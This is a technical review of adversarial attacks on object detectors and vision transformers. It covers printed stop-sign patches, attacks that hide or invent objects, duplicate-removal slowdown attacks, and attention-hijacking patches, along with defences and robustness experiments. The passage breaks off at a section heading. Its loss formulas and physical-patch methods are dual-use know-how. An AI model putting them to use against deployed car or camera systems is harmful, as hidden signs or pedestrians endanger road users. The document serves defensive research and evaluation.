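In December 2017 Lu, Sibai and Fabry, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, produced the kind of pattern that they had doubted could exist. On a single image, tiny changes were enough to make Faster R-CNN miss a stop sign. To find one pattern that worked across views, they filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and took five frames from each. They marked the sign's eight corners by hand, so that software could paste the same pattern into every frame in the right perspective. The attack then minimized

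$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{b}\, s_b(x_i),$$

where $s_b(x_i)$ is the stop-sign score of box $b$ in frame $x_i$. It lowers the highest score because a single box above the detection threshold is enough for the detector to find the sign.

They made three patterns, all obvious to the eye. Faster R-CNN detected the sign in only one of 62 attempts when the patterns were pasted digitally into frames from videos kept back for testing. The patterns were less effective when printed. The detector found the signs with the two milder patterns in 65% and 43% of frames, compared with 58% and 48% for real signs nearby, so those patterns had little or no effect. The third and most extreme pattern worked better. The detector found that sign in 37% of frames, compared with 74% for the real sign, but still found it in 56 of the 69 frames taken from close up. Patterns confined to a small part of the sign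 worked only occasionally.

The stop-sign group first answered with a short paper, *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017). It described a video in which YOLO detected a stickered sign only when the camera was close, but gave no counts. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) presented the full method. YOLO v2 divides the image into a grid of 19 × 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each, or 1,805 in all. The group's early patterns failed because different cells have to detect the sign as it moves across the image. The group solved this by randomly placing and rotating the sign at each optimization step, while lowering the highest stop-sign probability in any box. They also penalized abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, because smoother patterns worked from further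 away.

Eykholt and colleagues tested this disappearance attack with a poster that covered the whole sign and with two rectangular stickers. A creation attack used stickers meant to look like a stop sign to YOLO but not to people. The attack first raised YOLO's confidence that a box contained some object, and then the probability that the object was a stop sign. When several copies were stuck on a cupboard and an office wall, YOLO detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. They called these results preliminary.

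In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) attacked Faster R-CNN using Expectation over Transformation, a standard form of the same averaging over views. They pasted a stop sign onto varied backgrounds at random sizes, positions and rotations. Several region proposals can cover one sign, so they averaged the classification loss over all of them. Gradients can't pass through the step that discards surplus proposals, so they reran the proposal stage at each iteration and treated its output as fixed when computing the gradient. They changed only the red part of the sign so that people could still read the white lettering.

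Their most conspicuous patterns worked very well in a car park, where a real sign stood beside the altered one. The detector found the real sign in every frame and the altered signs in only 1 of 1,217. One pattern was meant to make the detector report a person, and did so in 47% of frames. The less conspicuous patterns did much worse. They prevented a correct detection in 13% to 53% of the 15 indoor photographs of each sign, compared with 73% to 93% for the conspicuous ones.

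| Attack and pattern | Detector | Setting | Frames without a correct detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, extreme pattern | Faster R-CNN | Drive-by | 63% (real sign: 26%) |
| Eykholt and colleagues, poster | YOLO v2 | Indoors / outdoors | 85.6% / 72.5% |
| Eykholt and colleagues, stickers | YOLO v2 | Indoors / outdoors | 85.0% / 63.5% |
| The same poster, as a transfer attack | Faster R-CNN | Indoors / outdoors | 85.9% / 40.2% |
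| The same stickers, as a transfer attack | Faster R-CNN | Indoors / outdoors | 58.9% / 18.9% |
| Chen and colleagues, three conspicuous patterns | Faster R-CNN | Drive-by | 99.9% (real sign: 0%) |

Eykholt and colleagues' rates may include frames in which the detector would have missed an ordinary sign too. The background also affects detection. Chen and colleagues objected that Lu and colleagues had tested their sign against backgrounds with which it contrasted poorly, and the counts support this objection. Against trees, Faster R-CNN detected the extreme pattern in 13 of 77 frames and the real sign in 71 of 77. The gap was much smaller against the sky, where it detected the pattern in 65 of 132 frames and the real sign in 80 of 128.

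### What the box search costs an attacker

Because they needed large patterns, Lu and colleagues concluded that box prediction acts as "a form of natural defense". Their result on single images is evidence against applying this conclusion broadly, since tiny changes defeated Faster R-CNN even though it searched for its own boxes in those images. Large changes were necessary only when one pattern had to work from many viewpoints, and even larger ones when it had to survive printing.

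An attacker who prints a pattern to fool a classifier faces most of the same difficulties. In *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, a survey of more than 150 papers, Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022) explain that physical attacks in general need strong perturbations because a camera has to pick them up despite changes in lighting and shape. The stickers that fooled LISA-CNN were also plainly visible.

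Searching for a box does make printed attacks somewhat harder, because the attacker has to optimize over more positions and sizes and suppress every box that overlaps the sign. This may take a pattern that covers more of the sign. The random crops give the most direct estimate of how much imprecise boxes weaken an attack. On LISA-CNN, they lowered targeted success from 100% to 70%, and success at causing any wrong label to 90%. Outdoors, sticker attacks had success rates of 84.8% against LISA-CNN and 63.5% against YOLO v2. These rates are hard to compare because the first attack had to produce one particular wrong label, while the second only had to make the sign disappear, and the two networks have little in common. None of these experiments attacked the same backbone with and without a detection head, so it remains uncertain how much harder the box search makes an attack.

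The results support the suspicion that the original stickers failed on detectors mainly because they did not transfer. When Chen and colleagues tried their untargeted pattern on seven other detectors, six found the stop sign in all 15 photographs. These detectors search for boxes much as the original target did, so the box search cannot explain why the pattern failed on them. Some of the other patterns transferred better.

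### Modern patches and defences against them

Later printed attacks often used patches on clothing to hide people rather than road signs. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defences against patches from 13 attacks on 11 detectors. They generated 94 kinds of patch with white-box access to the detectors and built a dataset of 94,000 images. All the detectors search for their own boxes. Without a defence, their AP50 for people under attacks meant to hide them averaged 30.74 out of 100 and ranged from 4.56 to 65.14. Neither one-stage nor two-stage detectors were consistently safer, though the scores also reflect how well each detector performed before the attacks.

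Most of the defences look for the patch and remove it before detection. The best three, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, raised the average score to about 76, but PAD took around 30 seconds per image, far too long for a car. How accurately a defence located patches was a poor predictor of how well it protected the detector. NAPGuard located patches best, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at locating them.

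Those scores come from patches optimized against the detector alone. When Zheng and colleagues made adaptive attacks, most of the defences were much less effective. They easily bypassed SAC, which uses a segmentation network to find the patch. They got past LGS, which smooths areas of abrupt pixel change, by making the patch itself smoother. PAD held up relatively well, which they attribute to its large segmentation model being hard to optimize through. DIFFender, which relies on a randomized image generator, also lost less than NutNet did.

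PAD and DIFFender may appear resistant only because of gradient masking. The case for Zmask and Jedi is more convincing. Zmask looks for unusually strong activations inside the network and Jedi looks for unusually disordered pixels, and Zheng and colleagues found that patches without these properties are less effective. However, neither defence did especially well against ordinary patches, with average scores of 56.71 for Zmask and 58.85 for Jedi.

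Attackers face a similar trade-off with patches that look like natural images. The defences did little against these patches, and SAC did nothing against one kind, but the patches also did much less damage. Without a defence, scores were 71 to 73 under these patches, compared with 34 to 44 under three conspicuous kinds. With PAD in place, people were still easier to detect under the natural-looking patches than under the conspicuous ones.

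The ranking was a less useful guide once the patches were printed. Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 kinds of printed patch, and PAD fell behind many of the other defences because it often mistook people for patches and removed them. The attacks weakened with distance and worked best when the camera was within about 30 degrees of facing the patch head-on.

### Commercial traffic-sign recognition

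An attacker usually cannot inspect how a car's sign recognition differs from a research detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes printed signs, made without access to the car's model, that consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four recent cars from popular brands. They reproduced three published attacks that hide signs, including Eykholt and colleagues' method for detectors, and generated each one separately against YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. They then drove each car past altered stop signs or 25 mph signs at 5 mph, three times for each combination.

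Of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 never worked and two worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the same car, so a low average across cars does not mean that every car resists these attacks. One of the two used Eykholt and colleagues' method, whose stickers had transferred to Faster R-CNN in only 18.9% of outdoor frames.

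Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is a major reason for the low average. After detecting a sign for one second, three of the cars kept it in memory until they drove past its position, even if a minute went by without it. An attack that hides a sign from such a car therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect the sign, while an attack that creates a phantom sign only has to succeed once.

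Suppose the approach to a sign contains five such moments, all independent. An attack that hides the sign 80% of the time at each moment must work at all five, so it succeeds with probability $0.8^5$, or 33%. An attack that creates a phantom sign 20% of the time at each moment needs to work only once, so it succeeds with probability $1-0.8^5$, or 67%. The phantom attack is therefore more likely to succeed, even though a detector's two stages make a sign easier to hide than to create.

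Wang and colleagues applied this kind of calculation to white-box attacks on research detectors. Eykholt and colleagues' attack hid the sign in an average of 56.8% of frames, but in only 10% of those taken from 5 to 10 metres away. Its estimated success rate against a system with memory was 6.6%. For another method, the estimates were 45.1% for hiding a sign and 87.6% for making the detector see one that wasn't there. The hiding estimates may be too low, because an attack that works at one distance probably tends to work at the next.

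Memory also cannot explain every failed attack on real cars. The one car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the car fooled by two of them had memory. Many of the other attacks probably failed because their patterns transferred poorly to the cars' detectors. The search for a box is a less likely reason, because Wang and colleagues computed every pattern on detectors that also search for their own boxes.

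## The extra targets in an object detector and how much they matter

After its backbone, a convolutional detector has parts that propose boxes, judge whether they contain anything, label them, adjust them and remove duplicates. Researchers have attacked nearly all of these parts, and undefended detectors fail almost completely under attack. The parts seem to matter much less to robustness after adversarial training. In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, Li, Chen and Hu (2023) found that three very different detection heads were about equally robust on the same backbone, and that a more robust backbone improved all three.

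### From features to a final set of boxes

YOLOv3, for example, is a one-stage detector whose backbone turns the image into features on three grids, with 13 × 13, 26 × 26 and 52 × 52 cells. Each cell predicts three boxes, for a total of 10,647 candidates per image (Wang, Li and colleagues, *Daedalus*, 2019). Each candidate has a position and size, an objectness score (the estimated probability that the box contains any object) and a probability for each class. The detector multiplies the objectness score by the highest class probability to get the candidate's confidence, and discards candidates below a threshold. Several candidates usually remain for each real object, so a final step, non-maximum suppression, removes the duplicates. Faster R-CNN differs mainly in that it labels only the few hundred boxes its proposal network selects.

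| Step | What it decides | What an attacker can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals or grid cells | Where an object might be | No candidate box on a real object |
| Objectness score | Whether a box contains an object | A vanished object or an invented one |
| Class label | What the object is | A wrong label, as in a classifier |
| Box regression | The exact position and size | A misplaced or badly sized box |
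| Duplicate removal | Which boxes repeat each other | A flood of boxes, or a long delay |

Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) argue in *TOG* that a detector's extra targets give it a larger attack surface than a classifier has. Detectors do have more ways to fail, but the extra targets matter only if they are easier to attack than the class label or more useful to an attacker.

### Attacking every proposal

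Faster R-CNN labels each proposal separately, so an attacker can treat it as several hundred classifiers that share one image. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, built an attack called DAG (dense adversary generation) on this idea. For each proposal $t_n$ with correct label $l_n$, DAG picks a random wrong label $l'_n$ and changes the pixels to lower

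$$\sum_{n}\big[f_{l_n}(x,t_n)-f_{l'_n}(x,t_n)\big],$$

where $f_c(x,t_n)$ is the score of class $c$ on that proposal before softmax. At each step, only the proposals that still have the correct label contribute to the gradient.

Changing the pixels can change the proposals, which complicates the attack. After Xie and colleagues had fooled the detector on its original proposals, the altered image sometimes produced new ones that the detector labelled correctly, so they attacked many more boxes. The proposal network normally drops a box that overlaps a better one by more than 0.70. Raising that limit to 0.90 increased the proposals from about 300 to about 3,000 per image, so almost any box the detector might choose was within a few pixels of one they had attacked.

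Searching for boxes gave the attacker about ten times as many targets to cover, but it did not protect the detector. On PASCAL VOC, a detection dataset with 20 categories, four versions of Faster R-CNN fell from between 59 and 72 mAP to between 2 and 6. The attack took fewer than 50 steps on average and typically changed a pixel value by less than one unit on the 0 to 255 scale. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of the perturbation, it barely lowered mAP, so the damage came from the pattern of the noise and not the amount.

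### Hiding and inventing objects

One-stage detectors have an objectness score for every candidate, and an attacker can push all of these scores in the same direction. The training loss of YOLOv3 has terms for objectness, box position and class. In the vanishing attack by Chow and colleagues, the attacker lowers this loss while pretending that the image contains no objects. The terms for real objects then disappear, leaving a multiple of

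$$-\sum_{i=1}^{S}\log(1-\hat C_i),$$

where $\hat C_i$ is the objectness score of candidate $i$ and $S$ is the number of candidates. The sum is smallest when every score is zero.

The attack that invents objects takes the detector's output on the clean image as correct and raises the loss, which fills the image with confident false boxes. In a follow-up, *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020), both attacks use the gradient of the objectness loss alone. A third attack keeps the boxes and changes only the labels, much as the attack on DenseCap kept the boxes and changed the captions. The table gives mAP on PASCAL VOC with a perturbation limit of about 8/255 and ten gradient steps. In the last column, the target for each object was the class with the lowest predicted probability.

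| Detector | No attack | Objects vanish | Objects invented | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 83.43 | 0.31 | 1.41 | 1.73 |
| SSD, 300-pixel input | 78.09 | 5.58 | 7.34 | 0.78 |
| SSD, 512-pixel input | 79.83 | 9.90 | 8.34 | 0.77 |

Attacking the existence of objects worked slightly better than attacking their labels on YOLOv3 and somewhat worse on SSD, another one-stage detector. These differences are little evidence of which target is weaker, because every score was close to zero, but the scores do show that attacking the labels alone was enough to ruin these detectors.

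The extra targets matter more for the kind of harm they allow than for how far they lower mAP. Two attacks can both lower mAP to about 1 but have very different consequences. An attack that hides every pedestrian may cause a car to hit one, while an attack that adds hundreds of imaginary pedestrians may keep the car from moving.

### Boxes too small to count as duplicates

Non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident box of a class and discards every other box of that class that overlaps it by more than a threshold, often 0.45. It then repeats this with the remaining boxes. The rule is fixed and has no useful gradient, but an attacker doesn't need one because changing the boxes before this step is enough.

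Suppose two candidates for the same stop sign are each 100 pixels square, with centres 20 pixels apart horizontally. Their overlap is 0.67, so the detector discards one of them. If an attacker shrinks both to 20 pixels square without moving their centres, the boxes no longer overlap, and both survive. The simplest version of the attack in *Daedalus* does this to all the candidates of a chosen class by lowering the average of

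$$(c_i-1)^2+\left(\frac{w_i h_i}{W H}\right)^2,$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence of box $i$, $w_i$ and $h_i$ are its width and height, and $W$ and $H$ are those of the image. The confidence term gets the boxes past the threshold, and the area term makes them too small to overlap. Wang and colleagues report that 99.9% of the resulting detections were false and that mAP fell to 0.

### Slowing the detector down

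Processing many candidates also takes time. If no boxes overlap, duplicate removal has to compare every pair, and $n$ candidates make $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. That is 3,160 comparisons for 80 candidates and about 40 million for 9,000. *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) uses this to slow YOLO down. (The worst case is quadratic, not factorial as the paper states.) The paper computes a single perturbation that an attacker could add to every frame of a video. The loss function rewards higher confidence in weak candidates and smaller boxes, and it penalizes dropping objects that the detector found in the clean image.

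The delay occurs in the added component. YOLO's network performs the same number of operations on every image of a given size, and Shapira and colleagues failed to slow it with an earlier attack on classifiers. However, some classifiers can also be slowed, such as those that stop early on easy images.

The attack caused more delay when it made the detector lose more of its original detections, so an attacker who wants the slowdown to go unnoticed has to accept a smaller one. On driving scenes, a mild version raised the number of candidates from 80 to 9,000 and the time to remove duplicates from 2.2 to 13 milliseconds, while the detector still found 77% of the original objects. An aggressive version produced 19,200 candidates and took 37.1 milliseconds, but the detector found only 18% of the objects. The most striking result, a drop from about 40 to 16 frames per second on video, used the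 aggressive settings.

*Overload* (2024) describes a similar attack that made a detector on a small Nvidia device take up to ten times as long per image. Monteuuis and colleagues then tested four such attacks under more realistic conditions in *Latency NMS Attacks* and concluded that the attacks have very little practical effect. They caused smaller slowdowns than claimed and did not transfer to other models. Shapira and colleagues had already seen this failure to transfer, since their perturbation for YOLOv5 left YOLOv3 with only ten candidates. To attack several versions at once, they had to include all of them when computing the perturbation.

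*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines this re-test, in which Monteuuis and colleagues timed duplicate removal on artificial sets of boxes and compared the times with limits of 100 to 500 milliseconds. On a graphics processor, no attack could produce enough candidates to exceed those limits, partly because the detectors cap the number at 25,000 in YOLOv5 and 8,000 in YOLOv8. On an ordinary processor, attacks on YOLOv5 could make duplicate removal take as long as two seconds. The choice of limit also matters, because the 62 milliseconds per frame that Shapira and colleagues measured would be acceptable under a limit of 100 milliseconds but too slow for a camera that delivers 30 frames per second.

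One defence in the re-test lowered the maximum number of boxes the detector returns from 300 to 10. Gu and colleagues point out that this cap applies after duplicate removal, so it does not reduce the work the attack creates there. It does protect later stages, such as a tracker that follows objects from frame to frame, though a cap of 10 would also hide real objects in a busy street. Capping the boxes that enter duplicate removal would limit the delay, but it could also discard real objects.

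Detectors that need no duplicate removal avoid this delay, but the extra detections can still reach the tracker. Gu and colleagues describe an attack on such detectors that slowed the tracker but not the detector. With a budget of 8/255, the whole pipeline took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long with one tracker and missed no deadlines. With a much larger budget of 32/255, it took up to 13.54 times as long with another tracker and missed every deadline. Adversarial training also helps. *Can't Slow Me Down* (2025) describes a form of it that raised an attacked detector's speed from 13 to 43 frames per second on a small Nvidia computer.

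### Patches outside the box

A bounding box gives an object's position, but the detector may have used evidence from anywhere in the image to find it. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) exploited this in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* by putting a 100 × 100 pixel patch in the top-left corner of 416 × 416 pixel images. They used only images in which the patch did not overlap any object of the class under attack. The patch lowers the probability of that class wherever an object of the class appears, but does not lower the objectness score.

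Saha and colleagues' adversarial patch lowered YOLOv2's mAP from 76.04 to 55.42. White patches and random noise had no such effect, and the researchers ignored false detections on the patch itself, so the drop came from real objects that the detector no longer recognized. A single patch for each class, computed in advance and applied to new images, did about as well. The attack is much weaker than those that change every pixel, but it shows that an attacker may be able to hide pedestrians from a detector without changing how they look.

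The patch works because YOLO processes the whole image at once, and by the last layer each location has received information from everywhere. A bounding box therefore can't be relied on to keep the background from affecting a detection. R-CNN, an older detector, cut out each region and processed it separately, but it was slower and less accurate. Classifiers share this weakness because they also process the whole image, so a patch beside the main object can fool them too.

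How much of the image each feature draws on may affect a detector's robustness. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that two-stage detectors are harder to attack than one-stage detectors, partly because their features draw on smaller areas. But Zheng and colleagues tested patches that hide people from detectors and found no consistent advantage for either type.

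Saha and colleagues tried to limit the detector's use of context directly. Restricting each of the later filters to a single location gave poor accuracy on clean images. They got better results by measuring, during training, how strongly each detection depended on each location in an intermediate layer and penalizing dependence outside the box. This made the detector less sensitive to the corner patch. But context can also help a defender. *Connecting the Dots* (2020) describes a method that detects attacks by looking for regions and objects that do not fit together, and it works better when the scene contains more objects.

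### Testing defended detectors again

Nearly all of these attacks were on undefended detectors, and undefended classifiers fail just as completely. Li and colleagues studied defended detectors, first checking whether the published defences worked. A detector's training loss is roughly the sum of a label loss, which measures errors in the predicted classes, and a box loss, which measures errors in the positions and sizes of the boxes. Li and colleagues ran PGD with three objectives. The classification attack raises only the label loss, the box attack raises only the box loss, and the combined attack raises both, weighted to account for some classes having more objects in the image than others. They left out AutoAttack because it is slow on detectors and some of its attacks only suit classifiers.

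Each attack takes 20 steps, each a quarter the size of the budget. Earlier tests used steps as large as the whole budget. An attack that starts from the clean image and takes steps that large can only set each pixel value to the middle or an edge of its allowed range, so it cannot reach the values in between.

Using smaller attack steps completely defeated one defence, AARD, which has a component that distinguishes clean images from attacked ones and adjusts the detector accordingly. Its reported AP50 on PASCAL VOC was 41.5 under the classification attack at 8/255. When Li and colleagues ran the released code and weights with the same budget and smaller steps, AP50 fell to 0.7, below the 1.3 of the same detector with no defence. They found that the detecting component worked only against large perturbations, and that several small updates easily got past it.

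Two other defences, MTD and CWAT, scored higher, at 19.6 and 21.0 AP50. But ordinary adversarial training with the detector's own loss reached 20.7, so the special methods added almost nothing.

### Starting from a robust backbone

All three defences started with a backbone trained to classify clean ImageNet photographs, and used adversarial training only on the much smaller detection dataset. Li and colleagues instead started with a backbone that other researchers had already trained adversarially on ImageNet. They then trained the whole detector adversarially, but updated the backbone's weights at a tenth of the usual rate to preserve its robustness. To save time, they computed the gradients for the weights and the pixels together, so the training took about as much computation as ordinary training.

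For Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, the new recipe raised AP50 from 19.0 to 32.2 under the classification attack and from 58.5 to 69.7 on clean images. Extra training does not explain the gain, since training ten times as long with an ordinary backbone brought only a slight improvement, which then levelled off.

The low learning rate was important. Training the robust backbone at the full rate with the same optimizer gave a score under attack of only 21.2, hardly better than with an ordinary backbone. Freezing the backbone and training only the rest of the detector gave 30.0. Most of the robustness was therefore available from features the backbone had learned as a classifier, before it was trained on bounding boxes.

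### Three heads on the same backbones

Li and colleagues then compared three kinds of detector on COCO. Faster R-CNN works in two stages. FCOS predicts a box directly at each location of the feature grid, without starting from standard box shapes. DN-DETR is a detection transformer, which uses attention to predict the whole set of boxes. The table gives AP50, and the attacked rows all show results for the classification attack at 4/255.

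| Training and backbone | Faster R-CNN | FCOS | DN-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ResNet-50, no attack | 62.2 | 60.9 | 61.9 |
| Standard, ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Adversarial, ordinary ResNet-50 | 18.6 | 17.7 | 18.4 |
| Adversarial, robust ResNet-50 | 25.5 | 25.2 | 27.7 |
| Adversarial, robust ConvNeXt-T | 32.4 | 31.7 | 32.0 |

With the same backbone and training, the three detectors score within 2.5 points of each other. Replacing an ordinary ResNet-50 with a robust one adds 7 to 9 points, and moving to ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network of similar size, adds another 4 to 7. The pattern does not depend much on the attack. Under the most damaging of the three attacks for each detector, scores range from 24.0 to 27.4 with the robust ResNet-50 and from 30.4 to 32.4 with ConvNeXt-T.

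ConvNeXt-T differs from ResNet-50 in design as well as robustness, so Li and colleagues also compared two versions of ConvNeXt-T adversarially trained with different recipes. One had 44.4% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack and the other 48.8%. Detectors built on the more robust version scored 2 to 3 points higher under attack, which suggests that a more robust classifier makes the detector built on it more robust too.

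These results do not show whether detectors are more vulnerable than classifiers. The robust ResNet-50 has 36.4% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, and the detectors built on it score about 25 to 28 AP50 under attack, but these numbers are not comparable because the metrics, images and attacks all differ. The choice among the three detection heads made little difference to robustness, but since all three predict boxes, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of predicting boxes.

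Li and colleagues found that an attack that raised only the classification loss mainly caused detectors to miss objects or detect false ones in the background, errors that a classifier cannot make. A detector's label step has to tell objects from background as well as from one another, so attacking the label can also hide objects or create false detections. Detection was worst for small objects, with the robust ResNet-50 detectors scoring only 5 to 6 on the stricter COCO measure.

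### Attacks on box positions

The box coordinates are a detector's most obvious extra target, but attacking them seems to work poorly on these robust detectors. With the robust ResNet-50, attacking the box loss left AP50 at 40.5 to 44.4, compared with 25.2 to 27.7 for the classification attack. Adding the box loss to the classification loss weakened the attack on Faster R-CNN, leaving AP50 at 29.3 instead of 25.5.

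The scoring explains part of this, because AP50 still counts a box as correct if it has moved a little. When a correct box must overlap the true one by at least 0.75, the results for the heads are no longer similar.

| AP at an overlap of 0.75, robust ResNet-50 | Faster R-CNN | FCOS | DN-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 31.6 | 32.4 | 33.4 |
| Classification attack | 15.1 | 15.9 | 17.1 |
| Box attack | 17.0 | 28.0 | 25.0 |

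By this measure, attacking the boxes of Faster R-CNN does almost as much damage as attacking its labels, while attacking the boxes of FCOS lowers its score by only a few points. Some of the difference may come from the attack, since each detector has its own box loss and some may be harder to exploit. Still, the choice of head may matter to a designer who needs accurate positions, for example to guide a robot arm or judge the distance to a pedestrian.

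### Why the backbone matters more

If the backbone determines most of a detector's robustness, an attack computed on one detector should transfer best to others with the same backbone. Li and colleagues tested this on their robust detectors. DN-DETR with ResNet-50 scores 49.1 on clean images and 27.7 when attacked directly. Attacks computed on Faster R-CNN and FCOS with the same backbone lowered its score to about 34. Attacks computed on detectors with ConvNeXt-T, including another DN-DETR, lowered it to between 35.3 and 35.9. Attacks from the same backbone therefore transferred better, as expected, but only by one or two points.

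Undefended models show this more clearly. Xie and colleagues attacked a Faster R-CNN built on VGG-16 with perturbations generated on two other networks. Perturbations from a Faster R-CNN with a different backbone lowered mAP only from 68.88 to 66.63. Perturbations from a network that labels every pixel and draws no boxes, but shares the VGG-16 design, lowered it to 56.33. Sharing a backbone design mattered more than sharing a task, as also seemed to be the case when attacks transferred between the question-answering models MCB and N2NMN.

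Li and colleagues also used their finding to redesign the three detectors. They added three blocks to ConvNeXt-T and made the heads smaller, using 192 channels instead of 256 in Faster R-CNN and FCOS, and three encoder layers instead of six in DN-DETR. Scores under the classification attack rose by 0.8 to 1.6 points, with no loss of speed. Scores on clean images rose by about as much, so the new designs may just be slightly better detectors. Even so, Faster R-CNN lost more than half the parameters in its head without becoming less robust.

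Li and colleagues suggest that the backbone matters so much because it comes first. A small change to the pixels can grow as it passes through the layers, and later layers cannot easily correct a disturbance that is already large. To test this, they split an ImageNet classifier into early and late halves with about the same number of parameters, then trained one half adversarially while freezing the other. Robust accuracy at 4/255 was 38.56% when they trained the early half and 9.88% when they trained the late half. The classifier had no detection head, so the advantage of the early layers does not depend on predicting boxes. A detection head may have little influence on robustness mainly because it comes late in the network.

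## How a small patch can take over attention

Saha and colleagues' corner patch could hide distant objects from YOLO because convolutional features gradually gather information from the whole image. In a transformer, any token can take information from any other in a single step. The attention weights also depend on the image, so an attacker who controls one token can raise the weight the others give it. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) used this to lower a vision transformer's accuracy from 85.0% to 0.1% by changing 0.5% of each image. It is less clear whether attention makes transformers less robust than convolutional networks, because the ranking depends on where the patch is, how much the attacker may change it and the models' training.

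### From equal weights to one dominant token

A standard vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each into a token. It adds a class token, which gathers information from the others and from which the model predicts the label, for a total of 197. With the queries, keys and values as the rows of three matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the attention step is

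$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V ,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of each query and key. Each row of $QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k}$ holds the scores of one query with all 197 keys, which softmax turns into attention weights.

Suppose that all the scores are equal, so each token has a weight of 1/197, or about 0.5%. If an attacker raises the score of one key by $\Delta$, the weight of that token becomes

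$$a=\frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta}+196}.$$

A rise of 1 gives the token 1.4% of the attention, but a rise of 5.3 gives it half, and a rise of 9.9 gives it 99%. In the last case, the other 196 tokens share the remaining 1%, so the output contains almost no evidence about the object, even though the attacker changed none of the object's pixels.

If the model took a plain average instead, the attacked token would have a weight of 1/197 whatever its content. The attacker would have to change the token's value vector nearly 100 times as much to move the output as far as a token with half the attention can. Convolutions limit the attacker in the same way, because their weights stay fixed after training.

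Real transformers are partly protected against a patch that takes over attention in a single head. Each layer has several heads that compute their weights separately, and the layer adds their combined output to each token's previous vector instead of replacing it. An attacker therefore usually has to take over attention in several heads or layers.

### When one key can win every query

In the first layer, an attacker who controls one patch can change that token's key but not the other tokens' queries. Changing the key by a vector $\delta$ changes its score with query $q_j$ by $q_j\cdot\delta/\sqrt{d_k}$. If two queries point in opposite directions, any change that raises one score lowers the other. But if all the queries cluster away from zero, moving the key in their shared direction raises every score.

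Lovisotto and colleagues studied this in a simplified model. Each token has $d_k$ features drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. Multiplying the features by $-w$ gives the query, and multiplying them by $w$ gives the key, so a positive $\mu$ puts the queries and keys in separate clusters. The attacker lowers every feature of one token by $\epsilon$, which moves its key towards the queries. Its score with query $j$ then rises by

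$$\frac{w^2\epsilon}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_{i=1}^{d_k}x_{ji}\;\approx\;w^2\,\epsilon\,\mu\,\sqrt{d_k},$$

where $x_{ji}$ is feature $i$ of token $j$. The attack is therefore easier with large projection weights, many dimensions and well-separated clusters. With $w=\mu=1$ and 64 dimensions, an $\epsilon$ of 0.66 raises a typical score by 5.3. The rise varies between queries by only about 0.66, so almost all of them shift towards the same key.

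Lovisotto and colleagues counted a simulated attack as successful when at least 95% of the queries gave the attacked key a weight of 0.99 or more. The $\epsilon$ needed for success fell as any of the three quantities grew.

Trained transformers seem to meet these conditions. They use many dimensions, and learned offsets in their normalization layers and projections keep the queries and keys off centre. Training also enlarges the projections. A matrix's largest singular value is the most it can stretch a vector. For the combined query and key projections in the first layer, this value is about 0.8 before training, but 61 in a trained ViT-B and 175 in DeiT-B, which has the same design but a different training recipe. By the sixth layer, the trained values fall to 4.8 and 29.

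Some tokens also attract a lot of attention without any attack. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes background patches near the edges of images that receive disproportionate attention across many inputs. A patch attack may therefore exaggerate a pattern that ordinary training already produces.

### Why ordinary attacks underuse attention

A token with attention weight $a$ and score $s$ satisfies

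$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial s}=a(1-a).$$

This derivative is at most 0.25, when the token has half the attention. It falls to about 0.005 when the token's weight is 0.5% and to about 0.01 when the weight is 99%. *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) shows mathematically that when one token's weight is almost 1, the derivatives for all tokens approach 0.

Raising a token's score can greatly increase its weight even when the gradient is small. In the example with equal scores, raising one score by 5.3 increases the token's weight from 0.5% to 50%. Extrapolating in a straight line from the gradient would give only 3.2%, because the exponential grows much faster than the line.

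A changed pixel affects the output of attention in two ways, through the weights $A$ and through the values $V$. By the product rule,

$$\mathrm{d}(AV)=(\mathrm{d}A)\,V+A\,(\mathrm{d}V).$$

Lovisotto and colleagues measured both terms in trained models and found that the first was typically about 20 times smaller than the second. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small overall gradient doesn't weaken the attack. But the larger term usually determines the sign. The result is an unintended form of gradient masking, in which PGD mostly changes what the patch contributes and leaves its weight nearly fixed.

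The factor of 20 is a median over tokens and heads and does not hold everywhere. In the last layer of the smallest ViT, the first term was 44% as large as the second. An ordinary attack can therefore still influence attention, though less efficiently.

### A loss on the scores

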